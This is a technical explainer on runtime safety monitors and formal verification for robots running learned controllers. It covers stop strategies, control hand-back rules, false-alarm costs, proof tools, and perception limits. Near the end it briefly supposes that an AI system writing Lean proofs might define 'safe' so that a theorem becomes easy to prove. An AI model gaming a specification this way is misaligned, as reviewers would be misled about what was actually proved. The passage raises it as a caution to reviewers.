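A category 0 stop is the easiest to trust because it doesn't depend on the software, but the machine must be mechanically able to stop without power. If the warehouse robot had no spring-loaded brakes and friction slowed it by only 0.2 m/s², it would roll 10 m after losing power at 2 m/s. A category 1 stop can use the motors to brake, but whatever controls them during the stop becomes part of the safety system.

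ISO's industrial robot standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2024), distinguishes emergency, protective and normal stops. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button, while a safeguard such as a laser scanner triggers a protective stop. A safety monitor usually triggers protective stops, and may do so many times a day, so it matters how easily the machine can restart.

### Slowing down, waiting and yielding

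The monitor can use a milder action instead of stopping the machine if that is enough. At 1 m/s the warehouse robot needs less than half as much room to stop as at 2 m/s, so the monitor can slow it when somebody is still 5 m away and brake fully only if slowing has not worked. It could also make the robot hold position until the person has passed, or move aside.

*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) gives each hazard its own fallback. In the simulation, two delivery robots visit random points on a grid. If both head for the same point, one waits. If a robot's plan would take it off the grid, it skips to its next destination, and if its battery is low, it drives to its charger.

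Several monitors can raise alarms at once, and their fallbacks may conflict. A robot with a nearly empty battery should drive to its charger, but another robot may be in the way. Shivakumar and colleagues had to set the priorities by hand, ranking collision avoidance first, staying on the grid second and the battery third. The order also affects what a proof guarantees. For instance, a proof that the robot always reaches its charger in time no longer holds if a higher-ranked monitor can make the robot wait indefinitely.

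### The falling humanoid

Cutting power to a walking humanoid may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop, according to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. Its author, Nathan Bivans, is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety systems, but the physics supports the point. Suppose a 68 kg (150-pound) humanoid has its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor. If it stops balancing while leaning by 2°, it reaches 30° in roughly a second. By the time its centre of mass has dropped 0.8 m, the fall has released about 530 joules, compared with 34 joules if it walked into somebody at 1 m/s. A 1.75 m tall robot can also land on someone standing 1.7 m away, whom it would not have touched if it had stayed upright.

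Agility Robotics, an American company whose humanoid Digit carries goods in warehouses and factories, ran into this problem early. According to its *Built for the Real World*, the company first relied on a remote emergency stop and then added an external safety controller. If communication with that controller failed, Digit fell over, so the safety equipment had created a new hazard. Agility then moved a safety controller onto the robot and added a category 1 stop, which also works when communication is lost. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until Digit can stop without falling. Agility still kept these robots behind barriers.

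Agility designed Digit 5, which it unveiled on 15 September 2026, to work near people without barriers. When the robot detects somebody, it can step out of the way, stop or sit down. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, says the choice depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). The robot also gives visible and audible signals before it moves.

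Sitting down is a sensible choice because a seated robot can lose power without falling far. But sitting down takes balance, and the robot may have to start mid-stride while carrying a 50-pound load. If a trained network also controls the balance, the fallback depends on the kind of software the monitor was supposed to guard against. A verified monitor would then need either a separate, simpler balance controller or evidence that the robot can sit down safely from every posture the monitor allows.

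Experience so far provides little evidence on this question. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), but the earlier models had to work behind barriers. Even 65,000 hours without an accident would only support an accident rate below about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Claims Journal also notes that legged humanoids are less predictable than similar wheeled machines and pose a bigger risk to people nearby.

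Keeping a distance is not a complete solution either. Wheeled warehouse robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, but Agility's Melonee Wise told Tech Briefs that a humanoid's main value lies in touching things. A rule that stops a humanoid whenever a person comes close would prevent it from handing someone a box.

### The draft standard ISO 25785-1

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. A parallel ISO draft for other industrial mobile robots excludes balancing machines.

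The draft is meant to deal with all significant hazards during intended use and foreseeable misuse, but only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It does not apply to homes, to robots that a person steers by remote control, or to dangerous loads such as molten metal. A second part will cover integrating the robots into a particular workplace.

The public summary does not specify how a robot has to stop. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. That approach would allow sitting, kneeling or stepping aside, but each manufacturer would have to show that its method works. The project began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, so publication is due around mid-2028, nearly two years after Digit 5's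 debut.

### When the controller may take over again

After the danger has passed, the robot needs its learned controller back to do any useful work. The original Simplex designs focused mostly on taking control away. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, adds a rule for returning control and proves that switching in both directions is safe.

Let S be a set of safe states that the machine never leaves under the fallback controller, and let S′ be a smaller set inside S. The monitor checks the state s once every Δ seconds. Reach(s, 2Δ) is the set of states the machine could reach from s within two periods, whatever commands it receives.

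- While the learned controller is in charge, the monitor switches to the fallback if Reach(s, 2Δ) is not entirely inside S.
- While the fallback is in charge, the monitor returns control if s is in S′.

The monitor checks two periods ahead because its next check is one period away, and the fallback then needs time to act before the machine can leave S. For the same reason, the designers must choose S′ so that no commands can take the machine out of S within two periods of a hand-back. The proof depends on which commands the learned controller could issue, but not on how it chooses them.

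Chattering arises unless the rule for handing back control is stricter than the rule for taking over, as the braking robot shows. The robot's safety margin is h = 4(d − d₀) − v², where d is the distance to a pallet, d₀ is the smallest distance allowed and v is the speed. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.05 s and the network can accelerate the robot by at most 1 m/s². Over two checking periods (0.1 s), the network can reduce h by at most 0.6v + 0.03. This is 0.93 at 1.5 m/s, so the monitor brakes if h is 0.90.

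After one period of braking, h is still 0.90 but the speed has dropped to 1.4 m/s. At that speed the network could reduce h by at most 0.87 in two periods, so if the monitor used the same test to decide when to return control, it would do so immediately. If the network then accelerated again, h would fall to 0.47 within one period and the monitor would have to brake again, so the robot would move toward the pallet in jerks.

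SOTER's proof guarantees only that the learned controller keeps control for at least one period after a hand-back, a twentieth of a second in this example. To avoid the jerking, the designers have to make S′ smaller than the proof requires, for example by demanding h ≥ 2.

But then the robot would never move again, because braking keeps h constant and cannot raise it to 2. It would stand in front of the pallet until somebody moved one of them. Desai and colleagues therefore also require that the fallback can bring the machine from anywhere in S into S′ within a finite time, although the safety proof does not depend on this. A fallback that backs away from the pallet could meet this requirement, but the monitor would then also have to check the space behind the robot.

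Desai and colleagues tested SOTER in simulation and on real drones, and report that it kept the drones safe even when the researchers deliberately put bugs into the main controller. Their drone patrolled a city with no wind, where every obstacle was stationary and known in advance. In a warehouse, the state s would include people, and the robot could leave S′ because somebody walked toward it.

Returning control also makes more sense after some interventions than others. If a person stepped in front of the robot and has since left, the cause is gone, but if the network steered toward a stationary shelf, it may well do so again. A monitor could therefore count interventions and, after, say, the third in ten minutes, keep the fallback in control until somebody has checked the robot.

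### What false alarms cost

The most obvious drawback is lost work. If the warehouse robot stops for no reason ten times an hour and waits 20 seconds each time, it loses about 6% of its working time. If an employee has to walk over and restart it, which might take three minutes, it loses half. If it instead slows to 1 m/s for 4 m, it loses only two seconds each time.

On a road, a false alarm can cause the kind of accident the monitor was meant to prevent. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 45 m apart, and the monitor in the front car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes at 8 m/s². The driver behind reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². The front car stops after 56 m. The rear car needs 120 m to stop but has only 101 m, so it hits the stationary car at 15 m/s (54 km/h). If the monitor had braked at 4 m/s², the cars would have stayed at least about 31 m apart, but gentler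 braking would be worse if the obstacle were real. A false alarm can also take away something people need in an emergency. On American Airlines Flight 903, a monitor briefly blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to regain control.

People also respond to false alarms. Suppose the robot runs day and night, with ten false alarms an hour and one real hazard a month, so its operators see about 7,200 false alarms for every real one. They lose time every day but may never notice an accident the monitor prevented, so somebody will probably widen the limits or bypass the scanner. Because a disabled monitor misses every hazard, a more cautious setting makes the machine less safe beyond some point, even though the proof would still hold if the monitor were running.

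### Cautious or permissive?

A cautious threshold has the advantage of needing few assumptions. A monitor designed for the worst possible command does not have to predict what the network will do, and a wide margin also covers slow brakes and late measurements. Checking further ahead has a similar effect. In a drone simulation by Shivakumar and colleagues, checking two waypoints ahead instead of one kept the drone further from the walls.

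Bivans argues in Machine Design for more permissive systems, because most safety layers assume a worst case that rarely occurs and so keep restricting movements that would have been safe. Bivans proposes an additional layer that uses speed, floor friction, centre-of-mass height and crowding to slow or reroute the robot before a hard stop becomes necessary. Robots would also exchange information wirelessly with a central controller.

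Each of these inputs can be wrong, and the added layer is harder to verify than a distance check. The wireless part is a particular concern because, in Agility's early experience, losing a link was enough to make Digit fall.

Desai and colleagues let the programmer choose how often the monitor checks and how large to make S′. Checking more often and making S′ larger lets the learned controller run more of the time, but control may switch back and forth more often. They left finding the best values to future work.

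The two views conflict less if the threshold for intervening depends on the response. Slowing down has few drawbacks, so the monitor can do it early and on weak evidence. Hard braking can itself cause accidents, so the monitor should delay it until close to the last moment when it would still work. This last step should be simple and separately verifiable by engineers, and it must not depend on the milder steps having worked.

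## What can be formally proved about a monitor?

Engineers can prove that a monitor's decision rule keeps a mathematical model of the machine safe, that the source code follows this rule, and that the compiled program behaves like the source code. A product described as "verified" may have proofs of several of these properties or of only one. Engineers cannot prove that the rule covers every way the machine could hurt somebody, or that the model matches the real brakes and floor.

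| Link | What engineers can prove | Typical tool | What they still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety property | The written rules do not contradict each other | A program that translates structured English into logic | The rules cover the hazards that matter |
| Model of the physics | The fallback keeps the modelled machine in the recoverable set | A theorem prover that handles differential equations | The real machine behaves as the equations describe |
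| Decision rule | Every command the rule lets through also keeps the modelled machine in that set | A theorem prover or a model checker | Measurements are correct and arrive on time |
| Source code | The code makes the same decisions as the rule | A program verifier, or a generator that writes the code from the rule | The tool interprets the programming language correctly |
| Compiled program | The processor's instructions produce the same outputs as the source code | A verified compiler, or a checker that compares the two versions | The processor carries out the instructions correctly and in time |

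A theorem prover checks every step of a mathematical proof, while a model checker goes through all the states a program can reach. Proofs about different parts of a monitor must also have consistent assumptions. If the proof of the decision rule assumes a check every 0.05 s but the compiled program sometimes needs 0.08 s, a robot can still hit a pallet even though each proof is valid on its own.

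### The safety property

A proof shows that a monitor enforces a specified property, but choosing the right property takes engineering judgement. In two aircraft incidents, a monitor worked as designed but enforced the wrong property.

On 8 February 2005, one of the four engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran out of fuel, and a few minutes later another began to lose power. The aircraft had enough fuel on board to reach London, according to *Aircraft Accident Report No 4/2007* (2007), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). But the computer controlling the transfer of fuel to the tanks that feed the engines had lost its outputs almost eight hours earlier, so the pumping had stopped and the crew got no warning. A separate device produced a backup low-fuel signal, but the flight warning computer disregarded it whenever either of the two fuel computers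 was producing any output, and one still was. The crew landed in Amsterdam on three engines.

Bench tests found no fault in the warning computers or in the devices behind the backup signal. The fault was in the rule that the warning computer followed. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers have more sensor data and can judge fuel levels more accurately. The AAIB recommended that the backup signal always trigger a warning. It also noted that European rules required an independent low-fuel warning in small aeroplanes and helicopters but not in large airliners.

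In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled near West Palm Beach, rolled steeply left and right, and lost more than 3,000 feet. The computers behind its main displays monitor their data and restart when the data look implausible, for example when the roll angle changes by more than 40° per second. The designers took such a rate as a sign of bad data, but this aircraft really was rolling that fast. The false alarm blanked the displays for two or three seconds, "when the situation was at its gravest", as the first officer put it in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998). A valid proof that the software restarts whenever the roll rate exceeds 40° per second would not have helped the pilots, because the rule itself was wrong for this situation.

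Littlewood and Rushby propose taking the monitored properties from the system's safety case, the structured argument, with evidence, that the whole system is safe enough. The requirements for a single component mostly list tasks, such as pumping fuel when a tank runs low. Critical software usually performs these tasks correctly, so a monitor that checks them finds little, and any mistake in the list is carried into the monitor. A safety case contains conditions the whole aircraft must meet, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel among the tanks. A monitor for that condition could have warned the A340's crew hours before the engine stopped. For the warehouse robot, a component requirement might be "send the stop command within 20 ms of detecting a person", while the safety case would require the robot to be stationary before the person reaches it.

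This is only as good as the safety case, because the monitor will not check for a hazard that nobody considered. Some events are also hard to recognize from the available data. For Flight 903, Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anybody could have built a much better test for bad data, and suggest changing the design instead, for instance by adding checksums to the data. They treat the match between a monitored property and the real event as a matter of reliability, because the property may indicate the event well in some situations and badly in others.

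### The physics and the decision rule

For the braking robot, the next two links are short enough to prove by hand. The robot drives toward a stationary pallet at speed v, brakes at up to 2 m/s² and accelerates at no more than 1 m/s². Its safety margin is h = 4(d − d₀) − v², as before. Every 0.05 s the monitor applies one rule: if h ≥ 0.3v + 0.0075, let the network's command through, and otherwise brake fully. The claim to prove is

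h ≥ 0 → [(rule; motion)*] d ≥ d₀.

This is a formula in differential dynamic logic, a language for machines that combine software with physical motion. The star repeats the cycle any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So if the robot starts with h ≥ 0, it never comes closer to the pallet than d₀. The proof has three parts:

- As long as h ≥ 0, the robot is safe, because 4(d − d₀) is then at least v², which cannot be negative.
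- Full braking preserves h ≥ 0, because h stays constant.
- A command that the rule lets through preserves it as well. With acceleration a, h falls at the rate 2v(2 + a). The worst case is a = 1, where h falls by 0.3v + 0.0075 in 0.05 s, and the rule demands at least that much.

The proof holds for any controller whose commands stay within the acceleration limits.

In 2024, a team at NASA's Langley Research Center proved this kind of argument once for all Simplex systems. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, use Plaidypvs, a tool that adds differential dynamic logic to the theorem prover PVS. Their rule involves a safety property S, a condition M under which the learned controller may stay in charge, and a condition G from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. Anyone who applies it has to show that:

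1. at the start, S holds, and so does M or G;
2. whatever the learned controller does before the next check, S still holds afterwards, and so does M or G;
3. from any state where G holds, the fallback keeps S true.

The rule then guarantees that S always holds. For the braking robot, S is d ≥ d₀, M is h ≥ 0.3v + 0.0075, and G is h ≥ 0. A second rule covers systems that hand control back. A third shows that at least one run of the fallback restores M, but not that every run does.

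Slagel and colleagues apply the rules to three drone examples. In one, two drones fly toward each other and must stay a distance D apart. The fallback moves one drone sideways with acceleration A, and it has to take over at

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)),

where V is the top speed and τ the longest time between checks. With D = 10 m, V = 10 m/s, A = 5 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, that is 60 m. In another example, a fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace, so the designers need a warning ring around the area where the learned controller may fly. The ring has to be as wide as the distance flown between two checks plus twice the turning radius. The learned controller can be any program at all in these examples, as long as the aircraft's speed stays within known bounds.

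In the remaining example, one drone follows another. Working on the proof revealed that the time between the monitor's checks, τ, must not exceed the range of possible speeds divided by the braking rate. Designers who only run simulations can easily miss a condition like this.

The switching distance printed for this example is too short. With speeds between 4 and 10 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² and a check every 0.5 s, the follower brakes under the printed formula once the gap falls to 8.75 m above the minimum. But the gap can shrink by 12 m, with 3 m lost before the next check and 9 m during braking. This is probably a misprint, since PVS should have rejected a proof of the formula as printed. Engineers should copy thresholds from the PVS files, which contain the statement that was checked, instead of from the article.

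### Checking the model while the machine runs

These proofs apply to a machine that obeys the equations. Every model deviates from the real world, so *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns a proved model into formulas that a computer can check while the machine operates.

ModelPlex derives a formula from the proved model. The formula compares the values at one moment with those at the next and is true only if the model permits that change. Because ModelPlex obtains the formula by proof, nobody has to verify it separately.

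*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), which uses the method on a neural network that drives on a highway, gives a small example. A machine at position p must stay above zero, and its controller picks a new velocity v⁺ every T seconds. The formula is

p⁺ = p and p + T·v⁺ > 0.

The first half requires that the control software not change the stored position, and the second requires that the machine's position still be above zero after T seconds. At p = 0.10 m with T = 0.05 s, a velocity of −1.5 m/s passes because 0.025 m remains. A velocity of −2 m/s fails because the machine would reach zero. The monitor needs only these numbers, so it does not matter how the network computed the velocity.

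ModelPlex can also derive a check that the robot's actual motion matches the model. If the warehouse robot brakes at 2 m/s² in the model, its speed should drop by 0.1 m/s in 0.05 s. With worn brakes that deliver 1.5 m/s², it drops by only 0.075 m/s, and the check fails. In practice the model must allow a range, such as 1.8 to 2.2 m/s², because no real robot brakes at exactly 2 m/s². A wider range causes fewer false alarms but forces the monitor to brake earlier.

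Another drawback of a brake check is that it works only while the robot is braking. If the first hard stop of the day is to avoid a person, the check detects worn brakes too late. A test stop at the start of each shift would reveal them in time, but a proof cannot guarantee that the operators will do one.

### From formulas to machine code

A monitoring formula still has to be turned into a program. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built a pipeline from a proved model to machine code, with a proof for every step. *VeriPhy* has to bridge three gaps, and ModelPlex's run-time checks address the physical one.

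Another gap lies between real numbers and the limited-precision numbers a processor uses. If the true value of h is slightly below zero but rounds to zero, a simple program would let the command through. VeriPhy uses interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper bound for each value. If the bounds for h are −0.001 and 0.002, the command fails the test because h might be negative.

The last gap is between the controller model, which allows many possible commands, and machine code, which must produce a specific one. According to the *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), VeriPhy closes this gap with CakeML, a programming language whose compiler is proved to produce machine code that behaves like the source program. The pipeline can generate the resulting "sandbox" around the unverified controller for several types of processor.

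A chain of proofs is only as trustworthy as the software that checks it. The model's safety proof comes from KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, and the proofs about interval arithmetic come from another prover, Isabelle/HOL. The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* also describes a separate, verified checker for the proofs that KeYmaera X exports. Bohrer and colleagues tested the resulting monitors on ordinary robot hardware. The remaining assumption is that the physical surroundings match the model, and the monitors check for violations of it at run time.

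NASA's Copilot generates a monitor as a C program from a specification, written by engineers, of what to monitor. NASA uses Copilot on experimental drones and rovers. A monitor might check engine temperature, or whether an aircraft is still inside its authorized airspace. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) separates two tasks that people often conflate when they call a monitor "verified". Engineers have to validate the specification by making sure it expresses what they intended, and verify the C program by making sure it does what the specification requires.

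The tool CopilotVerifier automatically proves that a monitor's specification and its C program produce equivalent outputs for any stream of inputs. It proves each monitor correct separately, which is a much smaller job than verifying a compiler such as CakeML's. A verified compiler needs one very large proof that covers every program, and such projects have usually taken several people several years. CopilotVerifier's proof does not show that the specification is right for the physical robot. If somebody specifies a stopping distance of 2.5 m where the robot needs 3.5 m, CopilotVerifier will confirm that the C program uses 2.5 m.

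### LeanSafeHRC: proofs about a table of actions

Some recent projects prove the decision rule and the source code correct together. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for robots that share a workspace with people. The monitor is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover.

In each cycle, the monitor receives the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anybody is present and whether somebody has signalled an emergency. It assigns one of four risk levels based on these inputs and four thresholds: a warning distance, a stop distance, a maximum speed and a maximum force.

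| Risk level | Typical cause | Actions the policy allows | Action the monitor takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody is present, or the person is far enough away | All four | Continue |
| Warning | The person is within the warning distance, or the robot is too fast | Reduce speed, protective stop, emergency stop | Reduce speed |
| Danger | The person is within the stop distance, or the contact force is too high | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
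| Emergency | An emergency signal | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

The monitor determines a basic level from the distance and then raises it if the speed, the force or an emergency signal calls for a higher one. Rashid proves that this second step can never lower the level. The three main theorems hold for all thresholds and all inputs:

- Policy soundness: the monitor only takes actions that the policy allows at the current risk level.
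- No unsafe continuation: the monitor lets the robot continue only if the risk level is "safe".
- Minimal intervention: no milder action would have been allowed.

Rashid also ran the monitor on seven scenarios and proved the result of each. For example, excessive force leads to a protective stop even when the measured distance is safe.

The theorems are easy to prove because the monitor has one fixed action for each of four levels. They also guarantee less than their names suggest, because "safe" refers to the level the monitor has assigned. The warehouse robot at 2 m/s needs at least 3.32 m to stop for a person walking toward it. If the warning distance is only 1 m, the monitor rates the situation as safe when the person is 1.5 m away, so the robot continues and hits the person, although all three theorems hold. With a warning distance of 20 m, the theorem about minimal intervention would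 still hold, even though the robot would slow down for nearly everybody in the hall.

Rashid explicitly leaves the choice of thresholds to whoever installs the system. The proofs do not cover how the sensor values are produced, so if the sensors miss a person and report an empty workspace, the robot continues. The monitor also evaluates each moment separately, so it can switch rapidly back and forth when somebody stands right at the warning distance. Rashid has not yet connected it to a physical robot or to live sensors.

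In Lean, the definitions in the proofs are also the program that runs, so nobody has to show that a separate implementation matches the proved version. Lean still has to compile the definitions, and its proof checker does not verify that step.

### Safe-ROS: a proof that the robot will stop eventually

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a monitor to a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The robot runs on ROS, the most common software framework for robots. The monitor's only rule is that the robot must stop immediately when an obstacle is within 5 cm.

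The verification used a different tool for each link. FRET, a requirements tool, translated the rule from structured English into logic. The model checker AJPF then checked every possible behaviour of the monitor's decision program. Finally, the program verifier Dafny showed that the component that passes on or blocks commands to the wheels sends zero speed whenever the monitor has requested a stop, and otherwise leaves commands unchanged.

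Each step left a gap between what was proved and what the robot does. AJPF cannot handle explicit times, so the team checked "will eventually stop" instead of "must stop immediately". The check also covers only the program's record of the robot's state. The program records "stopped" after sending the stop command, whether or not the wheels have stopped turning. Dafny checked a simplified model that the team wrote by hand, not the real Python component. The real component resumes normal driving when no new stop signals arrive, while the model resumes only when it receives an explicit message. The proof therefore does not rule out the robot starting again too early because a stop signal was late.

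The rule also needs a speed limit. A robot with the warehouse robot's reaction time and brakes can stop within 5 cm only at 0.2 m/s or less. At 0.2 m/s, it travels 4 cm before the brakes act and 1 cm while braking. None of the proofs includes a speed or a braking rate, so they would also hold for a robot driving at 2 m/s.

In the laboratory, Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. In simulation, the monitor intervened so often that they had to adjust the navigation software. They acknowledge that the monitor and the navigation software run on the same computer and use the same laser scanner, so one fault could disable both. Ideally, the two would run on separate computers or processors and have redundant sensors. They also note that a simple hardware cut-off could do the same job as their current monitor. They chose an easy rule to test the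 method and want to try harder ones, such as guiding the robot back to the door.

### Cheaper proofs

Proofs of this kind used to require specialists and a lot of time, which helps explain why published examples are so small. Shared libraries reduce the work because engineers can apply existing theorems to a new machine instead of proving them again. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) presents a library of basic theorems about stability. It includes Lyapunov's theorem, the basis of the energy-like functions that many designers use to find a recoverable set, and the small-gain theorem, which shows when two stable systems remain stable when connected in a loop.

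A small core program, the kernel, checks every proof in Lean and accepts only valid ones, so it does not matter how somebody found the proof. This makes Lean a good match for AI systems, which can try thousands of approaches, because a wrong attempt uses only computing time. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, and the argument for the braking robot is trivial by comparison.

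AI saves the most work when a design changes. Suppose the manufacturer fits weaker brakes that deliver 1.5 m/s². The margin becomes h = 3(d − d₀) − v², the threshold in the decision rule changes too, and somebody has to redo the proof. An AI system could do that overnight, and Lean would check the result automatically. AI could also reduce the work of writing proofs about source code and compilers, which matters because verified compilers have taken years to build.

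But neither the library nor an AI system can prove that the brakes deliver 1.5 m/s², so somebody has to measure them. People also have to decide which hazards to guard against, although an AI system might suggest some that the engineers overlooked. An easier proof would not have helped the A340's designers, because the warning computer already did what they had specified.

Reviewers can leave the proof to Lean, but they have to read the definitions and the final statement line by line. Doll and Shames warn that Lean checks theorems but offers no guarantee about definitions, and that a slight change to a definition can make a false claim provable. An AI system that writes both the definitions and the proof might define "safe" in a way that makes the theorem easy to prove. For a small monitor, the text that only people can check may be a page or two, and reviewers could have more time for it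 if proofs take less effort to produce.

Lean's mathematical library still lacks a general result that solutions of differential equations exist for all time, so Doll and Shames cannot yet fully prove that a machine described by such equations is stable around a resting point. Older tools such as KeYmaera X are more advanced in this area, but they rely on outside software such as Mathematica for some steps.

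### FEARL: verifying part of the controller

Another approach puts the verifiable part inside the controller. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents a design called FEARL, which divides the controller into two networks. A large network condenses images and instructions into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network combines these numbers with readings from simple safety sensors, such as 11 laser distances, and outputs the final action. The small network has only two layers of 32 units, so existing tools can analyse it.

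The safety properties have the form "if the sensor readings are in this range, never choose these actions", such as never driving forward when an obstacle is right ahead. The analysis covers every list of numbers the large network could output, so the result holds even if that network misinterprets an image. The analysis identifies the inputs for which the small network is safe. For all other inputs, a conventional shield checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

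| Simulated task | Inputs certified as safe | Time for the analysis | Success rate without and with shield | Violation rate without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 23 s | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom network | 78.9% | 25 min | 73.1% and 71.3% | 1.3% and 0% |
| Indoor robot, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 45 min | 80.1% and 68.2% | 2.7% and 0% |
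| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 55 min | 89.6% and 87.2% | 1.6% and 0% |

The certificate is weaker than the proofs described above. It is designed to ensure, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the certified inputs are unsafe. That percentage weights all inputs equally, but a robot encounters some far more often than others. If the robot spent all its time in 1% of the input space, the bound for the custom indoor network would permit violations in 39% of its steps. The real rate is probably much lower, but the evidence for that comes from simulations, not from the proof.

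Corsi and colleagues also tested FEARL on a real indoor robot. None of the 18 runs with the shield ended in a collision, while 27.8% of runs without it did. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of runs both with and without the shield. Eighteen runs is a small sample, since a robot that collides in 15% of its runs would still have about a 5% chance of no collisions in 18.

The properties link sensor readings directly to actions and don't account for braking distance. That may be acceptable for the simulated indoor robot, which moves about 6 cm between decisions, but a faster robot would need thresholds derived from a physical model. The design also handles only hazards that simple sensors can detect, so it cannot, for example, prevent a robot from putting a glass too close to the edge of a table.

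The main advantage over a separate monitor is that the small network learns to do its task within the safety rules, so the shield rarely has to replace its actions (at most 1.13% of them in the simulations). Developers can also retrain the large network without repeating the analysis, provided they leave the small one unchanged. But they still need a shield for the uncertified inputs, and that shield needs to be verified too.

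## What if the monitor's view of the world is wrong?

A proof that the warehouse robot stops for anyone within 3.32 m doesn't help a person whom its sensors never detect.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigation reports were available. In three of them, the car failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. Even a monitor with a perfect decision rule would not have braked in any of the four crashes if it had relied on the same perception software.

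### Measurements and judgements

Some of a monitor's inputs are physical measurements, and others are judgements by a trained network.

| Input | How the machine obtains it | What can go wrong | How engineers can limit the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint speed | An encoder counts marks on a turning shaft | A cable breaks or the encoder slips | Compare two encoders |
| Contact force | A sensor measures how far a piece of metal bends | The reading drifts with temperature | Calibrate regularly and compare with the motor current |
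| Distance to the nearest surface | A lidar (laser scanner) times a reflected pulse | The reading is off by a few centimetres, or no pulse returns | Add a margin and test the scanner against a known target |
| "This is a person" | A network classifies camera pixels | The network misses an unusual posture or strange lighting | Test on many images, without a bound that covers all of them |

A monitor can often do its job without identifying what is in front of it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2025) gives the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Its monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to any obstacle, so it doesn't need to recognize humans. But a drone that needs a landing site without pedestrians has to detect the pedestrians in camera images, and no simple sensor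 can replace the neural network that does this.

Treating every obstacle alike can also stop a robot from doing its job. The warehouse robot has to drive right up to a shelf to fetch a box, but a monitor that treats the shelf as a person who might walk toward the robot at 1.6 m/s would stop the robot before it reached the shelf. Designers therefore have a reason to bring learned judgements back into the monitor.

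### Guaranteed detection with lidar

Bansal and colleagues analysed Depth Clustering, an existing program that finds obstacles in lidar data without a neural network. The lidar sends out beams at fixed angles, from steeply downward to slightly upward. The program calculates the slope of the line between neighbouring points where beams hit something. The slope is 0° on a flat floor and 90° on an upright surface. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, the program marks an obstacle.

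To prove that the program detects an upright obstacle, suppose two neighbouring beams hit the obstacle and the beams below them hit the floor. The slope is 0° on the floor, some angle α between the last floor point and the obstacle, and 90° on the obstacle. Either α or 90° − α is at least 45°, so the program always detects one of the two changes in slope. If the obstacle is so low that only one beam hits it, α has to exceed 10° for the program to detect it.

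Beams spread out with distance. Two beams 0.2° apart are 10 cm apart at 30 m and 26 cm apart at 75 m, so a distant obstacle has to be taller to catch two of them. Bansal and colleagues summarize this in a simple bound. The program always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar, its mounting height and the program's settings. For the 64-beam lidar on the cars of Waymo, the American robotaxi company, the required height stays below 0.5 m out to the full range of 75 m.

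The guarantee has three conditions:

- Every beam that hits something solid returns strongly enough to register. Fog, dust, glass and very dark surfaces can prevent this.
- The obstacle is wide enough that beams cannot pass on both sides of it. At 75 m, this means about 18 cm.
- At least one beam hits the ground in front of the obstacle. The lowest beam of Waymo's roof lidar reaches the ground 6.7 m away, so other sensors have to cover anything closer.

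The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Depth Clustering then groups the points and filters out noise, and a mistake there could still remove a real obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected and 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and concluded that the program had missed no obstacles. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels, and the other 10 were views of one vehicle that the program had detected but split into two boxes.

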